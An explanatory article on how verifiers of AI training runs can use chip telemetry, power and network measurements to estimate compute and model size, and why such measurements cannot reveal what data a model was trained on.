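# What chip measurements can and cannot show about the AI model being trained

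## What a verifier can measure and what the rules ask about

Verifying AI training means checking whether a company or government trained a model the way it says it did. Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months, and they draw enough power, give off enough heat and move enough data for an outsider to measure. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a monitoring system that builds on this physical footprint. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) later surveyed the instruments and institutions that such a system could use.

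The verifier checks whether a declaration about training is true. It may be a national regulator, a foreign government or an international body. The developer, which the papers call the "prover", trains the model and makes the declaration. Shavit assumes that the developer might gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still look compliant. Against such a developer, the verifier only has to make cheating likely to be detected, not impossible.

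Testing the finished model would be simpler, but Baker and colleagues point out three limitations. The developer may never release the model, a dishonest developer might recognise the test questions and doctor the answers, and a government may want to know about the model's training history as well as its behaviour.

### How a training run works

A language model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It handles text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. The weights start random, so the model's first guesses are useless. Training improves the guesses by repeating one step thousands or millions of times.

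The step begins with a forward pass. The chips take a batch of text from the training data, run it through the weights, and produce for each position a probability for every token that might come next. Software compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and condenses the error into a single number, the loss. In the backward pass, the chips work back through the same calculation to find how a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss. These values are the gradients. Finally the optimizer, the part of the software that adjusts the weights, moves each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the update is

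$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, g$

where $g$ is the gradient for that weight and $\eta$, the learning rate, is a small number that the developer chooses. The optimizers in common use also keep running averages of earlier gradients.

People usually measure a run's compute by counting its floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps it performs. The backward pass takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). Inference, which means using a finished model to answer a user's question, needs only forward passes.

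From time to time the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and usually of the optimizer's running averages too. Developers do this so that they lose only hours of work in a crash instead of the whole run. Checkpoints also interest a verifier because they record the state of the model at known points in the run.

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers split its weights across many chips. They also divide each batch of text among groups of chips. During every step, the chips exchange intermediate results and gradients over fast links so that they all start the next step from the same updated model. As Shavit notes, each chip therefore always holds an up-to-date fragment of the run.

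Suppose a developer declares a dense model of 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens with 4,096 H100 chips. "Dense" means that every weight is used to process every token, and the H100 is an NVIDIA data-centre chip. The declaration includes the number of chips, the number of tokens and the size of the model. A regulator will also want to know what the tokens contained and what the finished model can do.

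### What the instruments record

The most accessible readings come from the chips themselves. Rahman and Tajdari take readings once a second from nine counters that every recent NVIDIA chip offers through NVML, the company's management library. The counters measure how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and memory, and the data flowing in and out over PCIe, the connection between the chip and the rest of its server. Rahman and Tajdari call these signals "content-agnostic", meaning that collecting them gives no access to code, weights or training data.

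NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics* lists finer readings of activity in the tensor cores (the units that multiply matrices), activity in the circuits for different number formats, memory traffic, and transfer rates over PCIe and over NVLink, which connects chips directly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the H100 also has counters for floating-point operations and instructions. None of these readings records the program itself. NVIDIA describes the profiling metrics in its documentation as "interval averages, not a kernel trace" (a kernel is a small program that runs on the chip) and warns that they do not identify which line of code produced a value.

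One level up, at the server, operators already keep extensive records. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* describes a monitoring program that collects a description of each machine and recurring readings from its chips. Cloud companies log the type of chip, the chip-hours each customer used, the network layout and the bandwidth consumed, largely for billing and catching fraud. Ansari rates these cloud records as the most immediately available source of evidence. However, each provider's records cover only its own business, so they leave out developers that own their data centres.

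A verifier can count the bytes that pass over the network between chips, between servers, and between the data centre and the outside world. Baker and colleagues also discuss network taps that would capture the data itself, which is much more intrusive than counting bytes because the data can contain pieces of the model.

Utilities already meter the electricity used by whole facilities, and large training runs show up as long stretches of high consumption. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, an earlier language model whose training used roughly 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. A building's meter cannot separate AI training from a climate simulation, but measurements closer to the chip do better. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses changes in current, and sampled it ten million times a second.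 They recorded 930 five-second traces from seventeen language models and twenty-five non-AI programs. Using these traces, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in their classifier's training data. The optimizer's update was an especially recognisable part of the training signal.

Telemetry, the readings a chip reports about itself, comes from hardware in the developer's possession. Saleh K. (2026) warns in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current chips expose little telemetry an outsider can trust, and that a resourceful adversary can modify or virtualise the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp chose an external probe because an operator can fake or replay NVML readings. Even if every meter in the building with the 4,096 H100s gave accurate readings, the verifier would still have to connect the figures for arithmetic,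 energy and bytes to what the regulator wanted to know.

### What the rules concern

Shavit lists properties that a verifier might try to establish about a training run, and Baker and colleagues add hypothetical rules for international agreements. Together, these properties and rules cover five subjects.

- Total compute: how many FLOP went into the model. Some laws already set thresholds in these terms, although they depend on figures that developers report themselves.
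- The kind of data: for example, whether the training text includes code for exploiting security flaws.
- The training method: for example, what fraction of the steps used reinforcement learning, in which the software rewards a model for good outputs instead of showing it text to predict.
- Benchmark performance: how well the finished model scores on agreed tests, including tests that first give it some extra training on the task.
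- Intended use: whether the model is for civilian or military work, for public benefit or for crime.

A rule can combine several of these. In Shavit's example, a model that has had more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on writing code must stay below a certain score on a benchmark. If a run crosses a threshold, the developer might have to report it, seek approval before starting it, or add safety measures to the model afterwards.

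Stricter rules can be harder to verify. Baker and colleagues say their methods could in principle verify a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with an amount of computing small enough to fall within the margin of error.

Unlike the others, intended use is a fact about people's plans, and no file contains it. Baker and colleagues therefore replace a rule about use with one about something a verifier could look for. For example, a limit on military models might become a limit on training with weapons data. They concede that small models may often be enough for a narrow military purpose and would escape a regime aimed at large ones. They also leave open whether such a technical rule achieves the policy goal behind it, which needs a separate argument even if verification works well.

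Baker and colleagues argue that much of the work of verifying a rule about models, data or code is the same whatever the rule says. The verifier has to identify which models, data and code the developer really used, and can then run the appropriate tests on them. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the verifier therefore has to work out from meter readings which particular files were used.

### The semantic gap

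The table below shows what each measurement can reveal about the five subjects. "Hint" means a reading can help distinguish training from inference or show something about the rhythm of a run. A dash means even a perfectly accurate reading would not answer the question.

| Measurement | Total compute | Kind of data | Training method | Benchmark performance | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
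| Operations counted on the chip | Direct count | – | Hint | – | – |
| Chip utilisation, memory use and clock speeds | Estimate | – | Hint | – | – |
| Server logs of chip-hours and chip type | Upper limit | – | – | – | – |
| Bytes moved between chips | Cross-check | – | Hint | – | – |
| Current drawn by a chip, sampled rapidly | Cross-check | – | Hint | – | – |
| Electricity and heat of the whole building | Rough upper limit | – | – | – | – |

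The semantic gap is the difference between what hardware measurements record and what a verifier needs to know about a model to apply a rule. The term comes from computer security. Jain, Baig and colleagues explain in *SoK* that a monitor outside a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) sees raw memory but not the files and processes that give the memory its meaning. The tools they surveyed for bridging that gap could interpret the memory, but all of them implicitly assumed that the operating system under inspection was honest. A verifier of AI training is tempted to trust the developer in the same way, because the easiest way to interpret a meter reading is to ask the developer what the chips were doing.

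Part of the gap has narrowed. In 2023 Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or doing something unrelated, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) still listed reliable workload classification as unsolved. Gargiulo and Kulp's result is good evidence that verifiers can now do much of this classification from physical signals, at least when nobody is trying to hide what the chip is doing. But a verifier who knows only that a chip is training a model can tell very little about which model it is.

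Shavit writes that even when a verifier knows where the data centre is, there is "no easily-observable difference" between training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse. Both need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, which a meter does not measure, so a better meter would not help the verifier tell them apart.

How much the gap matters depends on the rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, restricts large-scale training itself and lists power, thermal and networking measurements among the ways to check compliance. It also allows for limits on the bandwidth between chips, to make forbidden training easier to distinguish from permitted inference. A verifier under that treaty mostly needs to know whether a large run is taking place. The gap matters much more for US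 export controls, because they are partly meant to prevent particular uses. The Department of Commerce justified its October 2022 restrictions on chip sales to China partly by the concern that buyers might use the chips to develop weapons or commit human rights abuses. Ansari observes that the controls themselves provide no way to verify end use after a sale. As a result, Shavit complains, restrictions aimed at harmful projects also affect beneficial ones.

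### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

If measurements alone cannot identify the model, the developer has to supply the missing files or at least some proof about them. Three standard cryptographic tools protect the verifier against a developer who rewrites those files after learning what the inspection will cover.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone who has the file can quickly recompute its hash, but nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

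A commitment is a hash that the developer hands over in advance. Suppose the developer gives the verifier the hash of a checkpoint in March, and the verifier asks for the checkpoint in June. If the June file produces the March hash, the developer has not altered it in between. The verifier has learned nothing about the weights in the meantime. (For a short or guessable file this secrecy fails, because the verifier could hash likely candidates until one matched. The developer therefore adds a long random string to the file before hashing it, and reveals the string later.)

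A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, extends this to a large collection. If the training data consists of four files, A, B, C and D, the developer first hashes each one. It then joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the pair, does the same for C and D, and finally joins and hashes those two results. The developer hands over only this last hash, called the root.

When the verifier asks to see file C, the developer sends C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The verifier hashes C, joins the result to the hash of D and hashes again, then joins that to the combined hash of A and B and hashes once more. If the result equals the root, C was in the collection when the developer made the commitment. The developer doesn't have to reveal A, B or D. Even with a million files, the verifier needs only about twenty extra hashes to check one.

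The developer of the 70-billion-parameter model could commit in this way to all its training data, in order, and to every checkpoint. That would stop it from changing its account later, but would not show that the account was true. A developer can commit to a harmless dataset and train on a different one, because nothing in the root connects the files to the 4,096 chips.

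## Estimating a training run from telemetry, power and network traffic

A verifier can learn a good deal from meter readings before it asks for any files. In the running example, the declared 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens determine how much arithmetic the training needed, while the 4,096 H100 chips and the length of the run determine how much the hardware could have done. If the two figures are far apart, something in the declaration is wrong. The estimates below assume that the meters work and that nobody has tampered with them.

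### Compute from the declared model

In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, which makes two FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, so it adds four more. Training a dense model therefore takes about six FLOP per weight per token:

$C \approx 6ND$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens. For the declared model,

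$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

The formula leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, mainly for attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with one another. Attention takes more computation as the passages in the training data get longer.

Ansari notes that the EU AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP have "high impact capabilities", and gives their developers extra duties. The declared run is 63% of that threshold, so a regulator would care a lot about an estimate that was 60% too low.

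The verifier also can't work out the size of the model from the total FLOP. A model with 35 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens also needs $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, as does a model with 140 billion parameters trained on 7.5 trillion tokens. To determine the parameter and token counts separately, the verifier needs other evidence of the model's size.

### Compute from the chips

The estimate from the hardware is

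$C = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak rate} \times \text{utilisation}$

A chip's peak rate is the most arithmetic it can do in a second, about $10^{15}$ FLOP for an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. Training is slower than this because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak rate that a training run achieves.

If utilisation is 40%, the 4,096 chips together perform about $1.64 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP per second. Dividing $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ by that rate gives 3.84 million seconds, or about 44.5 days. If the electricity records show heavy load for about that long, the declaration is at least consistent with itself.

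A verifier, however, has to work backwards from the 44.5 days, which it can measure, and must assume the utilisation and the number format. The table shows what it would conclude under different assumptions. The H100's peak rate is about twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

| Assumed utilisation | FLOP if the run used 16-bit arithmetic | FLOP if the run used 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
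| 30% | $4.7 \times 10^{24}$ | $9.4 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 40% | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 50% | $7.9 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 100% (upper limit) | $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{25}$ |

An error of ten percentage points in utilisation changes the estimate by about a quarter, while assuming the wrong number format doubles or halves it. At 40% utilisation, the format alone determines whether the run falls above or below the EU threshold. Other chips have an even wider spread between formats. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives peak rates for the A100, the H100's predecessor, that range from 19.5 trillion operations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 624 trillion in 8-bit integers.

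Some of the chip's counters can replace these assumptions with measurements, but the verifier has to choose the right ones. The "GPU utilisation" reading in NVML is the share of time during which at least one program was running on the chip, so it can stay at 100% throughout a run that achieves 40% of the chip's peak arithmetic rate. Readings from the tensor cores are much more useful because these units perform matrix multiplication, which accounts for over 90% of the floating-point operations in language models, according to Saleh K. Monfared and colleagues. NVIDIA's profiling tools also show which number formats are in use. However, Monfared and colleagues warn that whoever controls the host machine can reset or forge the counters.

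Even an accurate count of operations needs interpretation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham distinguish the operations that the hardware executes from those that the training algorithm requires, and the two counts can differ by a lot. To save memory, developers often discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. If they recalculate everything, the chips perform about eight FLOP per weight per token instead of six, and the counter for the 70-billion-parameter model would read $8.4 \times 10^{24}$ instead of the declared $6.3 \times 10^{24}$. A verifier who did not account for this recalculation might wrongly suspect that the developer had hidden a quarter of the work.

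### From energy to arithmetic

An electricity meter outside the developer's control avoids the problem of forged counters. Every operation uses energy, so it seems that the verifier could divide the total energy by the energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues write the relationship as

$P = rF + P_0$

where $P$ is the measured power, $F$ is the number of operations per second, $r$ is the energy that each operation costs, and $P_0$ is everything else, such as cooling and the power that idle chips draw.

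*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. At that rate, 4,096 chips would draw about 4.1 megawatts and use about 4.4 gigawatt-hours in 44.5 days. For a run of $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, that is about 2.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP, including overhead.

But even on one chip, $r$ varies with the number format, the voltage, where in memory the data sits, and the values being multiplied, since some values cause more transistors to switch than others. For an older generation of chips, Kimpson and colleagues cite estimates from 0.03 to 100 picojoules per operation. The meter records only the product of $r$ and $F$, so a few operations that each use a lot of energy can give the same reading as many operations that each use little.

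To find out how much this matters, they measured the range of energy use on A100s and calculated the largest amount of undeclared work that a power reading could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the most the machine could have computed in its declared number format. (The figure can exceed 1 because the undeclared work might use a faster format.) The calculation assumed a perfect meter, so a more accurate one would not lower the figure. But when the verifier could re-run the declared job and observe the chip's operating conditions, the figure fell to 0.059 in the most restricted case.

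For the running case, the electricity record is good evidence that a load of about the right size ran for about the right length of time, but poor evidence of the number of FLOP.

### Telling training from other work

The chip-based calculation assumes that the chips spent the 44.5 days training. Training and inference run on the same chips and use mostly the same matrix multiplications, but they differ physically in several ways.

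Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, because inference has no backward pass. It also needs more memory, because the chips have to hold gradients, the optimizer's running averages, and the intermediate results that the backward pass will use. Training steps follow one another at nearly equal intervals for weeks, whereas the load from inference rises and falls with users' requests. Each training step includes an optimizer update, which reads and writes a lot of memory but does little arithmetic. The chip's power drops briefly during this update. Gargiulo and Kulp used a current probe to separate training from inference on a single chip. They found that most of the useful signal lay below about 20 kilohertz, and their classifier lost little accuracy when they reduced the sampling rate by a factor of 256.

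*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) explains that a chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast a model can read a prompt, while memory speed limits how fast it can generate an answer. Reading prompts therefore looks more like training than generating answers does. Rahman and Tajdari also found that other workloads can resemble training when they tested whether the number of operations per byte of memory traffic could identify training on an H100. Of 286 configurations that were not training, most of them inference, 101 fell within the range typical of training. Because one measurement of how hard a chip is working is not enough, their classifier uses changes in the readings over time.

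They collected 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop GPU to the data-centre B200. By their count, the runs covered 162 different workloads, although their breakdown by category adds up to 149. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They split the readings from their nine NVML signals into windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculated 166 features for each window, including averages, variability, how closely the signal repeated itself after a few seconds, and how quickly memory filled up at the start.

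The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of several hundred decision trees. Rahman and Tajdari always tested it on runs excluded from its training data. It distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. When they trained it without data from one chip model and then tested it on that model, it was still more than 99% accurate on ordinary workloads. This matters because a verifier will not always have labelled examples from the hardware it is inspecting.

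The false-positive rate was 3.06%. If that rate applied to each 30-second window on each chip, a cluster of 4,096 chips running only inference would produce about 125 false alarms every 30 seconds. So instead of acting on single windows, a verifier would have to combine readings from many chips over hours or days, which is easy for a run that lasts six weeks.

The 98.2% may not hold in a real data centre. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips in one server, and a classifier can behave unpredictably on work that differs from the examples it learned from. Kimpson tried two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on new recordings from the same type of chip. One labelled every window of prompt-reading as training, while the other made this mistake only 2.4% of the time. A verifier could not have predicted these results from the classifiers themselves. Accuracy also falls when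 developers disguise their jobs.

Earlier work had shown that classification was possible in cooperative settings. Ansari describes classifiers that were built on labelled jobs from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster, and identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. They used cluster-wide power and network bandwidth, plus processor and memory activity on individual machines. Rahman and Tajdari get similar or better results from a few basic counters on many types of chip.

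A meter for the whole building may also be able to detect the rhythm of training. In a large run, all the chips calculate together and then exchange gradients together, so the facility's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts because chips overheat or one slow machine delays the rest. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. These results come entirely from simulated power data, and the detector also responds to other loads with a similar cycle.

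The verifier can also use the rhythm to check the developer's declared batch size. If each step takes one second, there are about 3.84 million steps in 44.5 days, so training on 15 trillion tokens would require a batch size of about 3.9 million tokens.

### Recovering the model's architecture

More detailed measurements can reveal something about the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of its parts, including the number of layers and the width of each layer (how many numbers represent a token as it passes through). Multiplying a matrix of $m$ rows and $k$ columns by one of $k$ rows and $n$ columns takes about $2mkn$ FLOP, so the model's dimensions affect how many operations the small programs running on the chip perform.

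*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses this relationship to check the size of a model during inference. Its public code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, includes tests on the H100 and two consumer chips with models from the GPT-2, Llama and Qwen families. If a cloud company promises its customers a model of at least a certain size, the software searches for a smaller model that could have produced the same counter readings. It accepts the company's claim if it finds none. The tests check whether the method accepts a claim 25% below the true size and rejects one 25% above it.

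Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave identifies families of inference jobs with 87 to 93% accuracy. Their own 98.2% is for a different task, telling training from everything else, so the figures are not directly comparable. Wave also needs much more intrusive measurement. It uses 24 counters from a tool that NVIDIA made for debugging, and Rahman and Tajdari put the overhead at 1,200 to 5,300%, which means a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. A verifier could accept this slowdown for a short test but not for a six-week training run.

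Physical emissions can reveal a model's architecture without slowing the chip. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 experiment by Maia and colleagues, who worked out the structure of neural networks from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Hu and colleagues, who recovered architectures by observing traffic between a chip and its memory. Gargiulo and Kulp list more recent attacks of this kind, some of which also target the weights.

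Most of this research comes from people studying how to steal models, and a developer would have good reason to object to such a probe in its data centre. Reconstructing the model in the running case is also harder than reconstructing one on a single chip, because each of the 4,096 chips holds only a fragment. The verifier would have to combine readings from many chips and work out how the fragments fit together. If it succeeded, it would learn the number of layers and their widths, from which it could estimate the number of parameters.

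### Traffic between chips

A verifier can estimate the model's size less intrusively by counting the bytes sent over the links between chips. These counts have to be taken inside the building. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that the gradient exchange stays on the internal network, and that a training cluster's outside connection carries only modest, irregular traffic such as data downloads.

How the chips communicate depends on how the engineers have divided up the work, and large runs usually combine several methods.

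- In data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different text. They exchange gradients at every step. The amount depends on the number of weights, and stays the same if the batches get bigger.
- In tensor parallelism, several chips share each matrix multiplication. They have to exchange results within every layer, so engineers usually keep these chips in the same server, where the links are fastest.
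- In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers. Each chip passes its results to the chip with the next layers, and the amount depends on the number of tokens and the width of the model.

A record of which chips communicate, how often, and how much they send can therefore show the layout. Suppose it shows that the 4,096 H100s form 64 groups of 64 chips, and that each group holds one copy of the model. For a 70-billion-parameter model, each chip would hold about 1.09 billion weights. If every gradient takes two bytes, each chip must combine about 2.2 gigabytes of gradients with those of its counterparts in the other 63 groups. With the standard method, each chip sends almost twice that amount, or 4.3 gigabytes per step.

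The verifier can reverse the calculation. Traffic of 4.3 gigabytes per chip per step implies 1.09 billion weights per chip, or 70 billion parameters across a group of 64 chips. This estimate assumes that each gradient takes two bytes. If the developer sends four-byte gradients, the same traffic implies only 35 billion parameters.

Pipeline traffic allows a separate check. If the model has a width of 8,192 and uses two bytes per number, each token adds 16,384 bytes each time it passes from one chip's layers to the next chip's. A standard dense language model has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters. With 80 layers, that is about 64 billion, which is close enough to the declared 70 billion given how rough the formula is. A mistake about the number format would affect the two estimates differently, so agreement between them is better evidence than either one alone.

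Memory provides a looser check. A common training setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer data. If each chip is the 80-gigabyte version of the H100, the 64 chips in a group have 5,120 gigabytes in total. If each group stores all this data for its own copy of the model, the model can have at most about 320 billion parameters.

These estimates are calculated with standard methods, and little experimental evidence supports them. Rahman and Tajdari say their classifier learned to recognise the NVLink traffic of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, split across several chips. However, their nine signals include PCIe data flow but not NVLink data flow, so the classifier can only have detected this traffic through its effects on other readings, such as power. They did not try to estimate model size. Byte counts also don't show what the messages contain.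 A verifier could address this only by hashing the traffic.

### What the verifier can say about the running case

Suppose that all these readings are trustworthy, that they agree with one another, and that the developer has disguised nothing. The verifier could then report the following:

> For about 44.5 days, 4,096 H100 chips worked together on what was very probably a single training run. They used mainly 16-bit arithmetic and performed between 4.7 and 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming a utilisation of 30 to 50%. The traffic between them fits a dense model of about 70 billion parameters. A model of that size would have processed between 11 and 19 trillion tokens.

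Dividing the FLOP range by $6N$ gives the token range. Reliable tensor-core counters would narrow both ranges, once the verifier had allowed for recomputation. The declared 15 trillion tokens is well within the token range, but so would be many other runs on the same amount of different text.

The report can also identify training activity without showing whether it improves the model. Kimpson recorded training runs in which the software calculated every update and then discarded it, so the model never improved. His detector flagged those runs just as it flagged real training.

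## Why identical counts can come from different training data

The verifier's findings about the 4,096 H100s are consistent with training on 15 trillion tokens of almost any text, because the number of operations in a training step depends on the sizes of the matrices the chips multiply, not on the values in them.

### Counting operations and bytes

To multiply two matrices, a chip takes a row of the first and a column of the second, multiplies them number by number, and adds up the results. For the row (3, 5) and the column (2, 7), it calculates 3 × 2 + 5 × 7, which takes two multiplications and two additions if the running total starts at zero. If the row is (0, 0) instead, the chip performs the same four operations and gets zero.

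NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* derives the $2mkn$ formula in the same way. The product of an $m$-by-$k$ matrix and a $k$-by-$n$ matrix has $mn$ entries, and each entry takes $k$ multiplications and $k$ additions. Chips often perform more operations than the formula gives, because they divide the result into fixed-size tiles and calculate a whole tile even when they need only part of it. In one of NVIDIA's examples, enlarging a matrix multiplication so that it needs 0.39% more arithmetic makes the chip execute 1.5 times as many operations. This overhead also depends only on the sizes of the matrices.

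The subject of a text has no effect on the sizes of the matrices being multiplied. The software gives each token a number from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a list of values for that number. If the 70-billion-parameter model has a width of 8,192, the lists for "virus" and "bread" both contain 8,192 values. A training sequence of 8,192 tokens then becomes an 8,192-by-8,192 matrix, and multiplying it by a weight matrix of the same size takes about 1.1 trillion FLOP whatever the text is about.

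The backward pass follows the same rule. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows that each multiplication in the forward pass leads to two more in the backward pass, each with the same number of operations. One finds the gradients for the weights, and the other carries the error back to the previous layer. The optimizer then does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each weight, regardless of the gradient's size.

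Network traffic doesn't depend on the subject either. A 16-bit gradient takes up two bytes whether it is zero or 1,000, so each chip sends the same 4.3 gigabytes per step for any dataset. (This assumes that the developer doesn't compress the gradients. Some compression methods send fewer bytes when many values are close to zero.)

### Three datasets of the same size

Suppose the developer could choose between three datasets, each with 15 trillion tokens. The first is general text from books and websites. The second replaces a large part of that text with papers and manuals on one hazardous subject, such as making pathogens more dangerous. The third contains the first dataset's tokens in random order. A model trained on the third could learn which tokens are common, but almost nothing about how they form words and sentences.

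The developer packs each dataset the same way, joining the documents end to end and cutting the result into sequences of 8,192 tokens. The model, batch size, number format and software are also the same.

| | General text | Text rich in a hazardous subject | Shuffled tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP, leaving out attention | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Extra FLOP for attention | about 15% | about 15% | about 15% |
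| Gradient traffic per chip per step | 4.3 GB | 4.3 GB | 4.3 GB |
| Data sent per token from one chip's layers to the next | 16,384 bytes | 16,384 bytes | 16,384 bytes |
| Number of steps | 3.84 million | 3.84 million | 3.84 million |

The loss would quickly reveal the shuffled dataset, because the model's predictions would stop improving early in the run. But the loss is a value in the developer's software, and counters for operations and bytes do not record it.

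Taking more of these readings would not help. Averaging many noisy readings can reveal a small difference, but here there is none. The counts are equally likely with all three datasets, so a verifier who put the chance of hazardous data at 5% before the inspection should still put it at 5% after reading every counter on every chip for all 44.5 days.

Shavit compares verifying AI training to nuclear inspections. The same types of centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or for weapons, but for weapons they have to run longer and in a different configuration, and an inspector can check for both differences. The three training runs have the same length and configuration, so a verifier would have no such differences to check for.

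A developer could also replace just 1% of the dataset, swapping 150 billion tokens of general text for the same number on the hazardous subject, and all the figures in the table would stay the same.

### Where the argument is exact

Dense training runs on different data perform exactly the same number of operations if they have the same model, software, number format, batches and sequence lengths, and if the chips perform every multiplication, including those with zeros. Standard matrix programs for dense training meet this last condition, but some systems for running neural networks skip multiplications by zero to save time. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes an attack that used the resulting differences in timing to predict how a network had classified its input.

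Events during the run can also change the total. For instance, an unusual batch of data can make the loss jump, and engineers sometimes respond by returning to an earlier checkpoint. The counts would include the repeated steps, but the verifier could learn little from them about what was in the batch.

Sequence length has a larger effect. According to How To Scale Your Model, the amount of arithmetic that attention requires in each layer during training is proportional to the square of the sequence length. For a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, attention adds about 4% to the other arithmetic if sequences have 2,048 tokens, 15% if they have 8,192, and 61% if they have 32,768.

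If the developer packs all its text into sequences of one length, the verifier learns only that length. But some software skips the attention calculation between unrelated documents in the same sequence. The number of operations then depends on document length, so a batch of whole books would take more arithmetic than a batch of short forum posts. This could help a verifier check a claim that a run used mostly long documents, but it would not distinguish a chemistry textbook from a history textbook of the same length.

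### Power depends on the values

Power readings can differ even when the counts are identical, because the energy per operation varies with the values being multiplied. Few of a multiplier's transistors switch when it receives the same inputs several times in a row, but many switch when the inputs change.

*DGEMM performance is data-dependent* (Cornebize and Legrand, 2019) found that the contents of matrices significantly affected how fast a CPU multiplied them, and suggested this kind of switching as a possible cause. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of matrix contents on an A100's power draw. The chip drew about 239 watts when every element of each matrix had the same value and about 398 watts, or 67% more, when the elements were random. The matrices were the same size in both cases, and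 the chip was only about 4% slower with the random ones.

Gregersen, Patel and Choukse, in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, tested more patterns and four number formats, including the 16-bit tensor-core arithmetic common in AI. Changing the values altered power use by up to 38%, while the time per multiplication stayed the same to within microseconds. The chip used less power when many values were zero, the values were sorted, or their bits were similar. Changing the spread of random values around zero made no significant difference. The trends were consistent across the A100, its predecessor the V100, and the H100.

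On a newer chip, the B300, the values also affected speed. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, timed a group of matrix multiplications at 31.1 milliseconds with random weights and 18.9 milliseconds with weights of zero. They suggest that the chip may have slowed down because it reached its power limit with the random weights, but they did not test this, and the figures come from a single run.

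All these experiments used artificial matrices, and the largest effects came from comparing random numbers with constants or zeros. Text on any subject becomes long lists of varied numbers, and most language models rescale these lists in every layer to keep their spread roughly constant. The difference in power between general and hazardous text is therefore probably much smaller than 38%, although the experiments do not rule out a detectable difference. The shuffled dataset might be easier to recognise, because a model that learns so little would have different weights and gradients.

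Research on smaller devices gives more reason to think that power measurements can reveal content. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) reviews earlier attacks and concludes that power traces contain information about both the model and its inputs. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, describes reconstructing input data as a potential threat. But an attacker who watches a small device process one input at a time has a much easier task than the verifier. In the running case, each group of 64 chips processes about 61,000 tokens in a one-second step, so a power reading taken once a second combines the effects of all those tokens.

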